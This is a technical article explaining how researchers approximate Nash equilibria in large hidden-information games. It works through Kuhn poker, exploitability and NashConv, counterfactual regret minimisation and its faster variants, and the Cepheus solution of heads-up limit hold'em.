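# Approximating Nash equilibria in large games with hidden information: what solvers achieve and what they cannot guarantee

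## Games with hidden information and what it means to solve one

A game has hidden information (technically, imperfect information) when a player has to act without knowing everything that has already happened. Chess and Go have no hidden information, since both players see the whole board. In poker each player holds private cards, in the board game Stratego each side conceals the ranks of its pieces, and in a sealed auction bidders do not know what the others have offered. Game theorists have studied poker since the field began. Émile Borel and John von Neumann both worked on it because they wanted a mathematical account of bluffing (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*).

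Solving such a game means, roughly, finding a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. A person can do this by hand for very small games. No computer can solve the largest games exactly, so researchers compute strategies that come close, which is called approximate solving. The remaining error may be measured, bounded or unknown.

### A game with three cards

The smallest useful example is a game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The rules in Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, are short. The deck holds three cards, which later writers call the jack, the queen and the king. Each of the two players pays one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The players then choose in turn to bet one chip or to pass, and only five courses of play are possible:

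| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | pass | second player wins 1 chip |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 chips |
| bet | pass | | first player wins 1 chip |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 chips |

Passing in reply to a bet means folding, and betting in reply to a bet means calling. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so this is a two-player zero-sum game.

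Kuhn poker has six possible deals, and each can be played in five ways, so there are thirty complete plays. The *game tree* shows them as branches from a single starting point. Each branching point is either a chance event (the deal) or a player's decision, and each complete play ends in a payoff. Hidden information is represented by grouping the game states that a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*. For example, a first player with the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two states form one information set, and the player must act the same way in both. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

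A *strategy* gives the probability of each action at each of a player's information sets. It is *pure* if every probability is 0 or 1, and *mixed* otherwise. The first player has three pure plans for each card (bet; pass, then fold to a bet; pass, then call a bet), and so has 3³ = 27 pure strategies. The second player must choose a response to a pass and a response to a bet, which gives four pure plans for each card and 4³ = 64 pure strategies.

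Most of these are plainly bad or at least superfluous. Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king. With the queen, the first player loses nothing by passing and deciding later whether to call, and the second player loses nothing by answering a pass with a pass. What remains is five numbers, for which Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, use Greek letters:

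- α: how often the first player bets the jack (a bluff)
- β: how often the first player, after passing with the queen, calls a bet
- γ: how often the first player bets the king at once
- ξ: how often the second player bets the jack after a pass (also a bluff)
- η: how often the second player calls a bet with the queen

Averaging the payoffs over the six equally likely deals gives the first player's expected result per hand, u:

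6u = (α − β) + η(γ − 3α) + ξ(3β − γ − 1)

Nearly everything in this section can be read off that line.

### Why bluffing has to be random

Suppose that the second player never bluffs with the jack after the first player passes (ξ = 0), and calls with the queen one time in three. The second player then bets after a pass only with the king, so the first player folds every queen, bets every king, and wins 1/18 of a chip per hand. Suppose instead that the second player bluffs with every jack (ξ = 1). The first player then calls with every queen, passes with every king in order to call the bluffs, and wins 1/6 of a chip per hand.

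The second player can bluff at a frequency between the two that the first player cannot exploit. When the first player holds the queen and faces a bet, folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 chips from a jack and loses 2 to a king. The second player was equally likely to be dealt either card but bets every king and only a share ξ of the jacks, so calling yields (2ξ − 2)/(1 + ξ) chips on average. This equals −1 when ξ = 1/3, so the first player then does equally well by calling or folding.

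The second player must bluff at the right frequency and also make each decision to bluff unpredictable. A player who bluffed on every third jack would have the right average, but an opponent who worked out the pattern could call on exactly those hands.

Kuhn found that the second player has a single optimal strategy, with η and ξ both equal to 1/3. The first player has infinitely many, one for each γ between 0 and 1, with α = γ/3 and β = (1 + γ)/3. At γ = 1 this player bets every king, bluffs with one jack in three and calls with two queens in three. At γ = 0 the player never opens the betting and never bluffs, but must still call with one queen in three, chosen at random. Every optimal strategy for the first player therefore involves randomness, but not all involve bluffing. If both play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which Kuhn attributed to having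 to take the initiative.

These results depend on the ratio of bet to ante, and Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios. When the bet is twice the ante, bluffing with the jack risks too much for what it can win. The first player then has a pure optimal strategy, which is never to bluff, open with the king, or call with the queen. The second player can play optimally by betting only with the king, and the game is worth 0 to both sides.

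### The game value and the guarantee

A *best response* is the strategy that wins the most against a given, known strategy. The strategies that won 1/18 and 1/6 above were best responses to a player who never bluffs and to one who always does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone, or in other words a set in which everyone is already playing a best response to the others. The name comes from Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, which treats games with any number of players. For two players with opposed interests the central result is older. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write in the same form with different symbols, comes to this:

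max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = v₁

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies and u₁ is the first player's average payoff. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second, knowing it, chooses the reply that minimizes u₁. On the right, the second player commits first. With mixed strategies the order makes no difference, and both sides equal v₁, the *game value*. In Kuhn poker it is −1/18 for the first player and therefore +1/18 for the second.

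The guarantee that makes equilibrium strategies attractive follows in a few steps. Let σ₁\* and σ₂\* form an equilibrium, so that the first player receives v₁. Now let the second player switch to anything else at all. By the definition of equilibrium the switch cannot raise the second player's payoff. Since the two payoffs always sum to zero, it cannot lower the first player's payoff either. Whoever sits opposite, then, σ₁\* brings at least v₁ on average. (On average only: any single hand, or any long run of bad cards, can still lose.)

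The payoff formula for Kuhn poker shows this. When the first player's values are optimal, with γ = 3α and 3β = 1 + γ, both brackets that multiply the opponent's choices, η and ξ, become zero. This leaves 6u = α − β = −1/3 whatever the opponent does.

An equilibrium strategy wins nothing extra from an opponent who never bluffs, even though that is a serious mistake. It gains only from cruder errors, such as calling a bet with the jack. Hoehn and colleagues therefore describe equilibrium strategies as safe, and point out that a first player who hopes to win in the long run has to deviate from equilibrium to exploit the opponent's particular mistakes, and can then be exploited in turn.

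In a two-player zero-sum game with many equilibria, the players don't need to choose the same one. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) notes that any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Two players who solve the game separately and find different solutions therefore both still get the game value.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

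For large games, the practical goal is an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. When ε = 0, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The usual yardstick in two-player zero-sum games is *exploitability*. For one seat, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011), define it as the game value minus what the strategy earns against a best response:

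δ₁(σ₁) = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b(σ₁))

where b(σ₁) is the best response to σ₁. In a large game nobody knows v₁, which looks like a problem. But v₁ and v₂ sum to zero, so when one adds the losses of the two seats the unknown values cancel:

NashConv = δ₁(σ₁) + δ₂(σ₂) = u₂(σ₁, b(σ₁)) + u₁(b(σ₂), σ₂)

exploitability = NashConv / 2

The exploitability of a pair of strategies is the average of what a perfect opponent would win against each one. Researchers also use NashConv, which is the sum of those winnings, so confusing the two measures puts a result off by a factor of two.

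Suppose that in Kuhn poker the first player uses an equilibrium strategy and the second calls correctly but never bluffs. Against a best response, the first player still gets the game value, so δ₁ = 0. The second player would earn 1/18 of a chip per hand with an equilibrium strategy but loses 1/18 to a best response, so δ₂ = 1/9. NashConv is therefore 1/9 of a chip per hand and exploitability is 1/18. When these two strategies play each other, the first player loses 1/18 on average, the same as if both were equilibrium strategies. Even a very long match between them would therefore not reveal the second player's mistake.

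If neither player can gain more than ε, exploitability is at most ε. But an exploitability of e allows one player to gain as much as 2e if the other can gain nothing, as in this example. Papers report exploitability in slightly different ways. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains a program to adapt to its opponents, reports NashConv divided by two, as here, while *Abstraction Agent* (2026) gives the same average as a fraction of the pot.

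### Three levels of "solved"

For games without hidden information the standard definitions come from the computer scientist Victor Allis, who took the terms themselves from suggestions by Paul Colley and Donald Michie. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three levels:

- *Ultra-weakly solved*: someone has determined the value of the starting position, but perhaps not how to achieve it. Hex is the standard case. The game cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the argument gives no hint of what it is.
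- *Weakly solved*: someone has found a strategy for both sides that secures at least that value from the start, using reasonable resources.
- *Strongly solved*: someone has found such a strategy for every legal position, including those that arise only after blunders. Tic-tac-toe qualifies, as do many chess endgames.

The clause about resources is needed because a complete search of the chess tree would solve chess in principle. Allis counts a game as solved only if it is at least weakly solved. Usage has since loosened. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), on a small version of the sliding-tile puzzle, calls a game weakly solved once the value of its initial state is known, which Allis would call ultra-weakly solved. A claim that a game is weakly solved therefore does not always mean that a strategy has been found.

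The lower two levels also apply to games with hidden information. For two-player zero-sum games, Bowling and colleagues equate the ultra-weak level with computing the game value and the weak level with computing a Nash equilibrium. By that standard, Kuhn weakly solved his game in 1950.

The strong level does not carry over, because a position after the start no longer has one value. In Kuhn poker, the value of the position just after the first player passes depends on which equilibrium that player follows. With γ = 0, the first player passes with every card, so the pass reveals nothing and the position is still worth −1/18 to that player. With γ = 1, the first player bets every king and a third of the jacks, so a player who passes holds a queen or, somewhat less often, a jack, and the position is worth −3/5. Both strategies are optimal, and the public events and the second player's strategy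 are the same in both cases. The values differ because the first player's *range*, the probability of each private hand the player could hold given past actions, is different.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) assigns a value to a position only in combination with both players' ranges. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) shows that the best play in one part of the game tree can also depend on what the opponent could have won in a part the players never reached. A poker program therefore can't search forward from the current position without considering how it came about, as a chess program can.

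Bowling and colleagues also had to account for poker values being averages, which can be fractional, whereas a chess position is won, lost or drawn. An algorithm that approaches an equilibrium step by step will always leave some error. They therefore call a game *essentially weakly solved* when the error is so small that a human lifetime of play could not show, with statistical significance, that the strategy is inexact. For the two-player poker game they studied, they set the threshold at one thousandth of a big blind (poker's basic stake) per hand. The term thus describes an ε-Nash equilibrium whose ε is justified by this criterion. It does not guarantee anything about positions that good play would never reach.

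### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Kuhn wrote the game as a table, with one row for each pure strategy of one player and one column for each of the other's, and solved the table. Solving such a table is a linear programming problem, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers handle well. But the table can have too many rows for this to be practical. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets by Bowling and colleagues' count, yet more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies.

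The *sequence form*, which Romanovskii introduced in 1962 and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed in the 1990s, avoids the table by assigning probabilities to each sequence of a player's own actions, so the linear programme grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. Solving the programme gives an exact equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the tree. In 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm used the sequence form on Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with about 3.9 million information sets after they removed its symmetries.

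In theory, then, two-player zero-sum games are tractable, and the obstacle is the size of the tree. The games that people actually play are far larger than these. In Texas hold'em each player receives two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. "Heads-up" means that two people play. In the limit version the bet sizes are fixed and each round allows at most four bets; in the no-limit version a player may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to everything in hand. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the information sets of the versions that research programs played against each other in the Annual Computer Poker Competition:

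| Heads-up hold'em | Information sets | After merging hands that differ only in suit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ |
| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $400 each | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁴⁶ |
| No-limit, $1–$2 blinds, $1,000 each | 7.23 × 10⁷² | 3.1 × 10⁷¹ |
| No-limit, $50–$100 blinds, $20,000 each | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ |

The limit figure comes from multiplying, for each round, the number of card combinations a player can have seen by the number of ways the betting can have reached a decision, then adding the results. In the last round there are about 56 billion combinations of private and shared cards and 5,670 ways to reach a decision, and their product is 99.8 per cent of the total. No-limit betting is harder to count because each bet changes which later bets are legal. Johanson's algorithm therefore tracked how many betting histories lead to each combination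 of chips remaining and bet faced, and it ran for nearly two days on the largest game.

In the no-limit games with $400 and $20,000 stacks, each player starts with 200 big blinds, so to a human they are almost the same game. But the second allows finer bets, which alone multiplies the number of information sets by more than 10¹¹³. Much of the size of no-limit poker therefore comes from distinctions such as betting $99 or $101, which Johanson thought would hardly ever matter. As the table shows, some papers give the size of no-limit hold'em as 10¹⁶¹ because they count before merging equivalent hands, and others give 10¹⁶⁰ because they count after.

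Johanson estimated that a standard solver would need 523 terabytes of memory to solve limit hold'em without simplification, which was beyond ordinary hardware in 2013 but still conceivable. The largest no-limit game would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes, where a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes. No improvement in hardware could provide that much memory, and *Abstraction Agent* (2026) still assumes that solving a large game exactly is intractable.

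The other obstacle does not depend on the size of the game. With three or more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, no known algorithm always finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, even when the whole game fits in a table. Every finite game still has at least one equilibrium, but it is less useful to a player in these games. The safety argument guaranteed a player a minimum result because the opponent could not gain by deviating, and that inference requires exactly two players whose payoffs sum to zero.

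## Running a solver until the error is small

When two players have opposed interests and the game tree fits in a computer's memory or on its disks, a program usually approximates an equilibrium by playing against itself thousands or billions of times and adjusting every decision a little after each round. Most solvers adjust decisions by *regret matching*, a rule that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000.

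### Regret matching by hand

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose a player throws scissors and the opponent throws rock. Rock would have drawn, scoring 1 point more, and paper would have won, scoring 2 points more, so the regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Regret matching gives each action a probability proportional to its regret, so the next strategy is rock 1/3, paper 2/3 and scissors 0.

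Regrets add up over rounds. If the player now throws paper and the opponent throws scissors, rock would have been 2 points better and scissors 1 point better. The totals for rock, paper and scissors become 3, 2 and 1, so the player next chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Actions with negative totals get no probability, and if no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

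Neller and Lanctot (2013) work through a similar pair of rounds in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. They warn that an opponent who knew the rule could do the same calculation, predict the player's bias and exploit it before the player's regrets adjusted. The rule becomes useful when both players follow it and the solver averages their strategies over all the rounds.

A solver also has no need to throw actual hands. It computes the payoff vᵗ(a) that each action a would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy, and compares that with what the player's own mixture σᵗ earns:

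rᵗ(a) = vᵗ(a) − Σ_b σᵗ(b) vᵗ(b)

Rᵀ(a) = r¹(a) + … + rᵀ(a)

σᵀ⁺¹(a) = max(Rᵀ(a), 0) / Σ_b max(Rᵀ(b), 0)

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves these strategies unchanged, so there is no need to tune a step size to the stakes of the game. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) gives a bound on the rule's regret that holds whatever the opponent does. Total regret after T rounds is at most Δ√|A|√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs and |A| is the number of actions. Average regret is therefore at most Δ√|A|/√T. In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 3.5/√T, or 0.035 points after 10,000 rounds.

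### Why low regret means a near-equilibrium

Regret compares a player with the best fixed alternative in hindsight, and at first sight that has little to do with equilibrium. The link comes from adding up the two players' regrets. After T rounds, the first player's average regret is what a best response would earn against the second player's *average* strategy, minus what the first player really earned per round. The second player's average regret has the same form. Since the real earnings of the two players sum to zero, they cancel, and what remains is

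average regret₁ + average regret₂ = u₁(b(σ̄₂), σ̄₂) + u₂(σ̄₁, b(σ̄₁)) = NashConv

where σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ are the average strategies. If both average regrets are at most ε, NashConv is at most 2ε. The average strategies therefore form a 2ε-equilibrium, and their exploitability is at most ε. The cancellation requires two players and a zero sum. With a third player the guarantee is gone, although Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, reports that the same methods produced winning three-player poker programs.

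### From one decision to a whole tree

Regret matching keeps one running total per action. Applied to a whole game, it would need a total for every pure strategy, which is impractical in Leduc hold'em and even more so in full poker. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* how to keep totals only for the actions at each information set. Their method, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), uses memory proportional to the number of information sets, whereas efficient linear programming methods need memory proportional to the square of that number.

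CFR runs regret matching separately at every information set, using a special payoff. The *counterfactual value* of action a at information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h, a)

The sum runs over the game states h in I. The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to h if player i were trying to get there. The term uᵢ(h, a) is player i's average payoff from taking action a at h if everyone then follows their current strategies.

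In Kuhn poker, for example, every player picks each action with probability 1/2 in the first iteration. Suppose the first player holds the queen, has passed, and faces a bet. The opponent may hold the jack or the king. Each deal has probability 1/6 and the opponent bets half the time, so each state has weight 1/12. Folding loses 1 chip in both states, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for a value of 0. The current mixture is worth −1/12. The regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so the player always calls here in the second iteration.

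The weights leave out the first player's own probability of passing. Against an opponent who bets and calls at random, opening with a bet on the queen earns more than passing, so in the second iteration the first player always bets the queen and never reaches the decision just described. CFR updates that decision anyway. Betting the queen is a mistake against a competent opponent, so the first player returns to passing with it in later iterations, and by then the solver has already worked out how to reply to a bet.

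Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall average regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. The reason becomes clear if we compare the player's strategy with the best alternative in hindsight, working backwards from the end of the game. At the last decision, switching to the alternative gains at most the regret at that information set, called the local regret. One decision earlier, the gain has two parts. Changing only the current action gains at most the local regret there, and changing the later decisions as well adds at most the amount already bounded in the previous step. Continuing to the start of the game adds one local regret per information set. The alternative strategy may never reach some of these sets, but including them cannot make the sum smaller because negative regrets count as zero.

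Combining this with the guarantee for regret matching gives the bound on a player's average regret in the whole game:

average regretᵢ ≤ Δ · |Iᵢ| · √|A| / √T

where |Iᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them.

### What a 1/√T rate costs

If error shrinks as 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many iterations, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. If error shrinks as 1/T, those factors are two and ten. Kuhn poker has a payoff range of 4 chips, and each player has six information sets with two actions each. The CFR bound for this game is about 34/√T, so guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 chips would take about 11.5 million iterations.

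Actual runs do much better than that. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified version of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. The strategy's exploitability within the simplified game was under 13 mbb/g after 200 million iterations and 2.2 mbb/g after 2 billion. Ten times as many iterations cut the error by a factor of up to six, compared with about three at a 1/√T rate.

The amount of work in an iteration also varies. Each of their iterations dealt one random set of cards and visited only the 18,496 states those cards allowed, so a single processor core completed about 750 iterations per second.

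### Faster variants

An action that did badly early on can build up a large negative total and stay out of the strategy until later gains cancel that total. *CFR+*, which the programmer Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014, resets negative totals to zero after each iteration, so an action returns as soon as it becomes useful. It also gives iteration t a weight of t in the average strategy and updates the two players' strategies in turn. Alternating updates speed up CFR considerably in practice, though they complicate the proofs.

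Resetting negative regret totals, as CFR+ does, doesn't help when a total is far too high. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a choice between actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration each action gets probability 1/3 and the mixture is worth about −333,333, which leaves the first two actions with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. The solver then drops the third action but splits almost evenly between the other two, and each further iteration changes their totals by only about half a point. CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations to choose the best action with certainty. *Linear CFR* weights iteration t's regrets by t, so the first iteration matters less over time, and it needs 970 iterations.

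*Discounted CFR* generalises this. On iteration t it multiplies positive regret totals by t^α/(t^α + 1), negative totals by t^β/(t^β + 1), and the accumulated average strategy by (t/(t + 1))^γ. Brown and Sandholm recommend α = 3/2, β = 0 and γ = 2, which keeps most of the positive regret and halves the negative regret on each iteration. They also tried linear CFR with negative totals reset to zero. This variant has the same proved bound as linear CFR but was slower than both it and CFR+ in their tests, so the bounds are a poor guide to which variant is faster.

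*Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) presents *Predictive CFR+*, which adds a forecast of the next regrets before choosing a strategy and corrects the forecast afterwards. Better forecasts lead to lower regret. In *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) trace a weakness in the rule to the length of the vector of a player's regret totals. The longer this vector is, the less each new regret changes the strategy. When the predictive rule lets the vector shrink, the player's strategy changes sharply and the opponent's forecasts fail. Their variant, IREG-PRM+, shifts the forecast so that the vector never gets shorter.

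The proof of its 1/T rate covers *matrix games*, in which each player makes a single simultaneous choice. For CFR on a game tree, the proof also needs an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. Even Kuhn poker fails that condition, because a player holding the king, the highest card, should never fold.

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (February 2026) reported CFR variants designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the system favours the versions that score well. The search started from CFR+ and scored candidates by their exploitability on four small games. The result, VAD-CFR, leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average. Removing that delay raised exploitability on games outside the search by a factor of about 100, more than removing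 any other component did. A stripped-down version, WOP-CFR, had about a quarter less error than VAD-CFR on the games outside the search but six times more on the four used in it, which suggests that part of VAD-CFR's complexity helped only on those four games. All the runs lasted 1,000 iterations, and the best delay for a longer run may be different.

The variants above normally visit the whole tree in each iteration. *Monte Carlo CFR* visits a random part and replaces exact regrets with estimates that are correct on average. Very large games leave little choice but to sample. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* points out that the programs that beat professionals at no-limit hold'em could not have computed their advance strategies with even a moderate number of full passes. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that in their poker setting, sampling the cards reduces the computation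 per iteration quadratically while the number of iterations needed grows only linearly. For limit hold'em, however, Bowling and colleagues found that CFR+ with full passes needed considerably less computation overall than the best sampling methods. More recently, *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) changes only how the solver draws chance events, not the regret estimates.

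*First-order methods*, which are outside the CFR family, treat finding an equilibrium as an optimisation problem and follow its gradients. The best known in this field is the *excessive gap technique*. It replaces each player's best response with a smoothed one that is penalised for straying from a reference strategy, then reduces the smoothing step by step while maintaining an inequality that keeps the true error below a known limit. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, tested it on endgames faced by Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at no-limit hold'em in 2017.

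| Method | Proved error after T iterations | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | order 1/√T | usually better than the bound |
| CFR+ | order 1/√T, with a constant twice as large as CFR's | often ten or more times as fast as CFR, and in many games faster than 1/T |
| Discounted CFR | order 1/√T | faster than CFR+ in every game Brown and Sandholm tested |
| Predictive CFR+ | order 1/√T, and no better on some 3 × 3 games | fastest on 16 of Farina and colleagues' 18 games, but behind discounted CFR on the deeper poker games |
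| IREG-PRM+ | order 1/T, under the conditions above | level with predictive CFR+ or better |
| VAD-CFR | nothing | lowest error on 15 of 18 small games after 1,000 iterations |
| Excessive gap technique | order 1/T | on Libratus endgames, faster than CFR with negative totals reset to zero, slightly slower than CFR+ |

The ranking of the methods changes with the game, so a sensible first step is to run two or three of them on a small version of the target game. Discounted CFR is a good starting point for poker, and predictive CFR+ for most other games.

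### The average strategy and the last one

The classical guarantees apply to the average of all the strategies played, and the most recent strategy can be much worse. In rock-paper-scissors, a player facing too much rock shifts towards paper, the opponent shifts towards scissors, and the player shifts back towards rock. Both keep cycling while their average strategies approach one third for each move. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, September 2026) lists known results on this problem. The current strategy of plain CFR diverges in rock-paper-scissors, and the current strategies under CFR+'s rule and the predictive rule fail to converge in a particular 3 × 3 game.

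The average strategy at an information set must weight each iteration by the probability that the player's own actions lead there. Suppose a player reaches an information set with probability 0.9 in one iteration and always calls there, then reaches it with probability 0.1 in a second iteration and always folds. Under the correct average of the two iterations, the player calls 90 per cent of the time, while an unweighted average would have the player call only half the time.

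Averaging requires storing a second copy of the strategy, and early mistakes stay in the average. With equal weights, the first iteration, usually uniform play, makes up 1/T of the average after T iterations. This limits how fast the average can improve, even if the current strategy is excellent. Solvers therefore often give later iterations more weight. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) lists the usual weights for iteration t as 1, t and t². The delay in VAD-CFR is also meant to reduce the influence of early iterations.

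*Regularised* methods remove the need for an average by changing the game. They add a bonus to each player's payoff for mixing, typically the entropy of the strategy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. In the original game, a player at a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the actions in the mixture, so the player has no incentive to correct a small drift from the right proportions, and the opponent's reaction to that drift starts the circling. With the bonus, each player has exactly one best mixture against any given opponent strategy, so drifting from it lowers the player's payoff. The swings then shrink, and the current strategy converges.

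A solver that adds an entropy bonus to the payoffs converges to the equilibrium of the altered game. Suppose the first player wins 2 points if both players choose their first option, wins 1 if both choose their second, and otherwise loses 1. In equilibrium, each player chooses the first option 40 per cent of the time. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the first player chooses it 49 per cent of the time and the second player 39 per cent, and the pair's exploitability in the original game is 0.098 points. With a weight of 0.1, it is 0.016. Solvers therefore reduce the weight during the run, or repeatedly re-centre the bonus on the latest solution so that the distortion disappears as the strategy approaches equilibrium. Self-play with neural networks uses the same approach because averaging many networks is awkward.

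Two results from 2026 show that some unregularised rules also converge in the last iterate. In the September paper, Li and Huang proved that the regret vector in IREG-PRM+ grows to a finite length and stops, so the size of the updates also settles. They proved that the current strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium, the convergence is *linear* if the final step size is small enough, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. They ran Kuhn poker as a matrix of its pure strategies, and their formula gave a factor of 0.950, which halves the error about every 14 rounds.

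That version evaluates the payoffs twice per round. In November, Li and Huang (2026) proved linear convergence with a single evaluation per round in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*. They also found that letting the players update in turn roughly doubles the speed near the solution. At best, the error shrinks by a factor of 1/√2 per round, so it halves every two rounds. Both proofs are for matrix games, and extending them to CFR on a tree remains open.

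### Limit hold'em as a full example

Bowling and colleagues solved heads-up limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus. Theirs is the largest published run of this kind to end with an exactly measured error in a game people play. The game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after merging equivalent hands, which made it about a thousand times larger than any game of hidden information solved before it.

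Storing a strategy and regrets for each of these as four-byte numbers would have taken 262 terabytes. The team scaled the values, truncated them to integers and compressed them about thirteen to one. They split the game into 110,565 parts according to the early betting and the first shared cards, and spread the parts over 199 machines. Each machine loaded one part at a time from its local disk, updated it and wrote it back. Another machine handled the start of the game. Disk access added about 5 per cent to the running time.

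The machines ran CFR+ with full passes through the tree, at 61 minutes per iteration. They completed 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days, which is about 900 years of work for a single processor core, and used 10.9 terabytes of disk. The team had observed that the current strategies in CFR+ regularly converge without averaging, so they used those as the solution. They also computed an average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

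The final exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g. The dealer's strategy wins at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent, and the other player's strategy keeps any dealer to at most 89.7, so the game value for the dealer lies between the two. The width of this interval is NashConv, which is twice the exploitability apart from rounding. The run also settled an old argument among players by showing that the dealer should almost never begin by just calling. The solution does so 0.06 per cent of the time.

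The general CFR bound is useless for this run. With some seven trillion information sets per player and 1,579 iterations, its upper limit on average regret is more than ten trillion big blinds per hand, in a game where nobody can lose more than 24. Zinkevich and colleagues showed a tighter bound for poker. The evidence that the strategy is good comes from computing an exact best response to it after the run. If the run had continued and the error had fallen at a 1/√T rate, halving it again would have brought the total running time to about nine months.

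### When to stop, and how to tell that a run has stalled

CFR can stop at any iteration and return a strategy, so the user has to decide what error is small enough. Bowling and colleagues based their threshold for an essentially solved game on how much luck affects results over a lifetime of poker. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. One hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so 1.64 standard deviations of the average over those hands is roughly 1 mbb/g, which is the threshold they used. The same calculation works for other games, using the number of plays that matter and the variance of one play. If the solver is working on a simplified game, reducing its error far below the error caused by the simplification has little benefit.

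Measuring the error takes a *best-response pass*, a walk through the tree that finds each player's best reply to the current solution. On a small game this can run after every iteration. On a large one it is better to run it at widely spaced points, for example each time the iteration count doubles. Some methods have the check built in, such as the excessive gap technique as Kroer and colleagues wrote it, which runs until the gap falls below a target. To track the error between checks, Li and Huang's September paper tried using the sum of the squared regret updates, which the solver already computes. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, the sum's growth per iteration tracked NashConv with correlations of 0.998 and 0.997 on logarithmic scales, and the sparse schedule used 126 and 64 times fewer best-response passes than checking every iteration. No theorem establishes this relationship for game trees,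 so the decision to stop should still rest on a best-response pass.

The most useful picture of a run is exploitability against iterations with both axes logarithmic. An error that falls as 1/√T gives a straight line with slope −1/2, and one that falls as 1/T gives a slope of −1. A line that bends towards the horizontal means that the run is stalling, and there are several common reasons:

- A regularised run levels off at a positive error while the strategy stands still. It has reached the equilibrium of the altered game, and the bonus has to come down.
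- Very large regrets from early iterations dominate the totals. In the example with the −1,000,000 action, each iteration of CFR+ at first changes the strategy by less than one part in a million, although the solver still picks the worse of the two remaining actions almost half the time. A strategy that has nearly stopped changing is therefore no proof of convergence. Discounting usually solves this.
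- With sampling, the estimates may be so noisy that the strategy keeps wandering around the solution. Larger samples or more averaging help.
- The solver stores regrets as rounded numbers, and the remaining updates are smaller than the rounding.

With CFR, it is normal for the exploitability of the *current* strategy to jump up and down while that of the average strategy keeps falling, and plotting both is useful. If neither falls from the beginning, the most likely cause is a programming error. Running the solver on Kuhn poker is a quick way to check for one, because it should reproduce the known game value of −1/18.

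## Shrinking a game that is too large to solve directly

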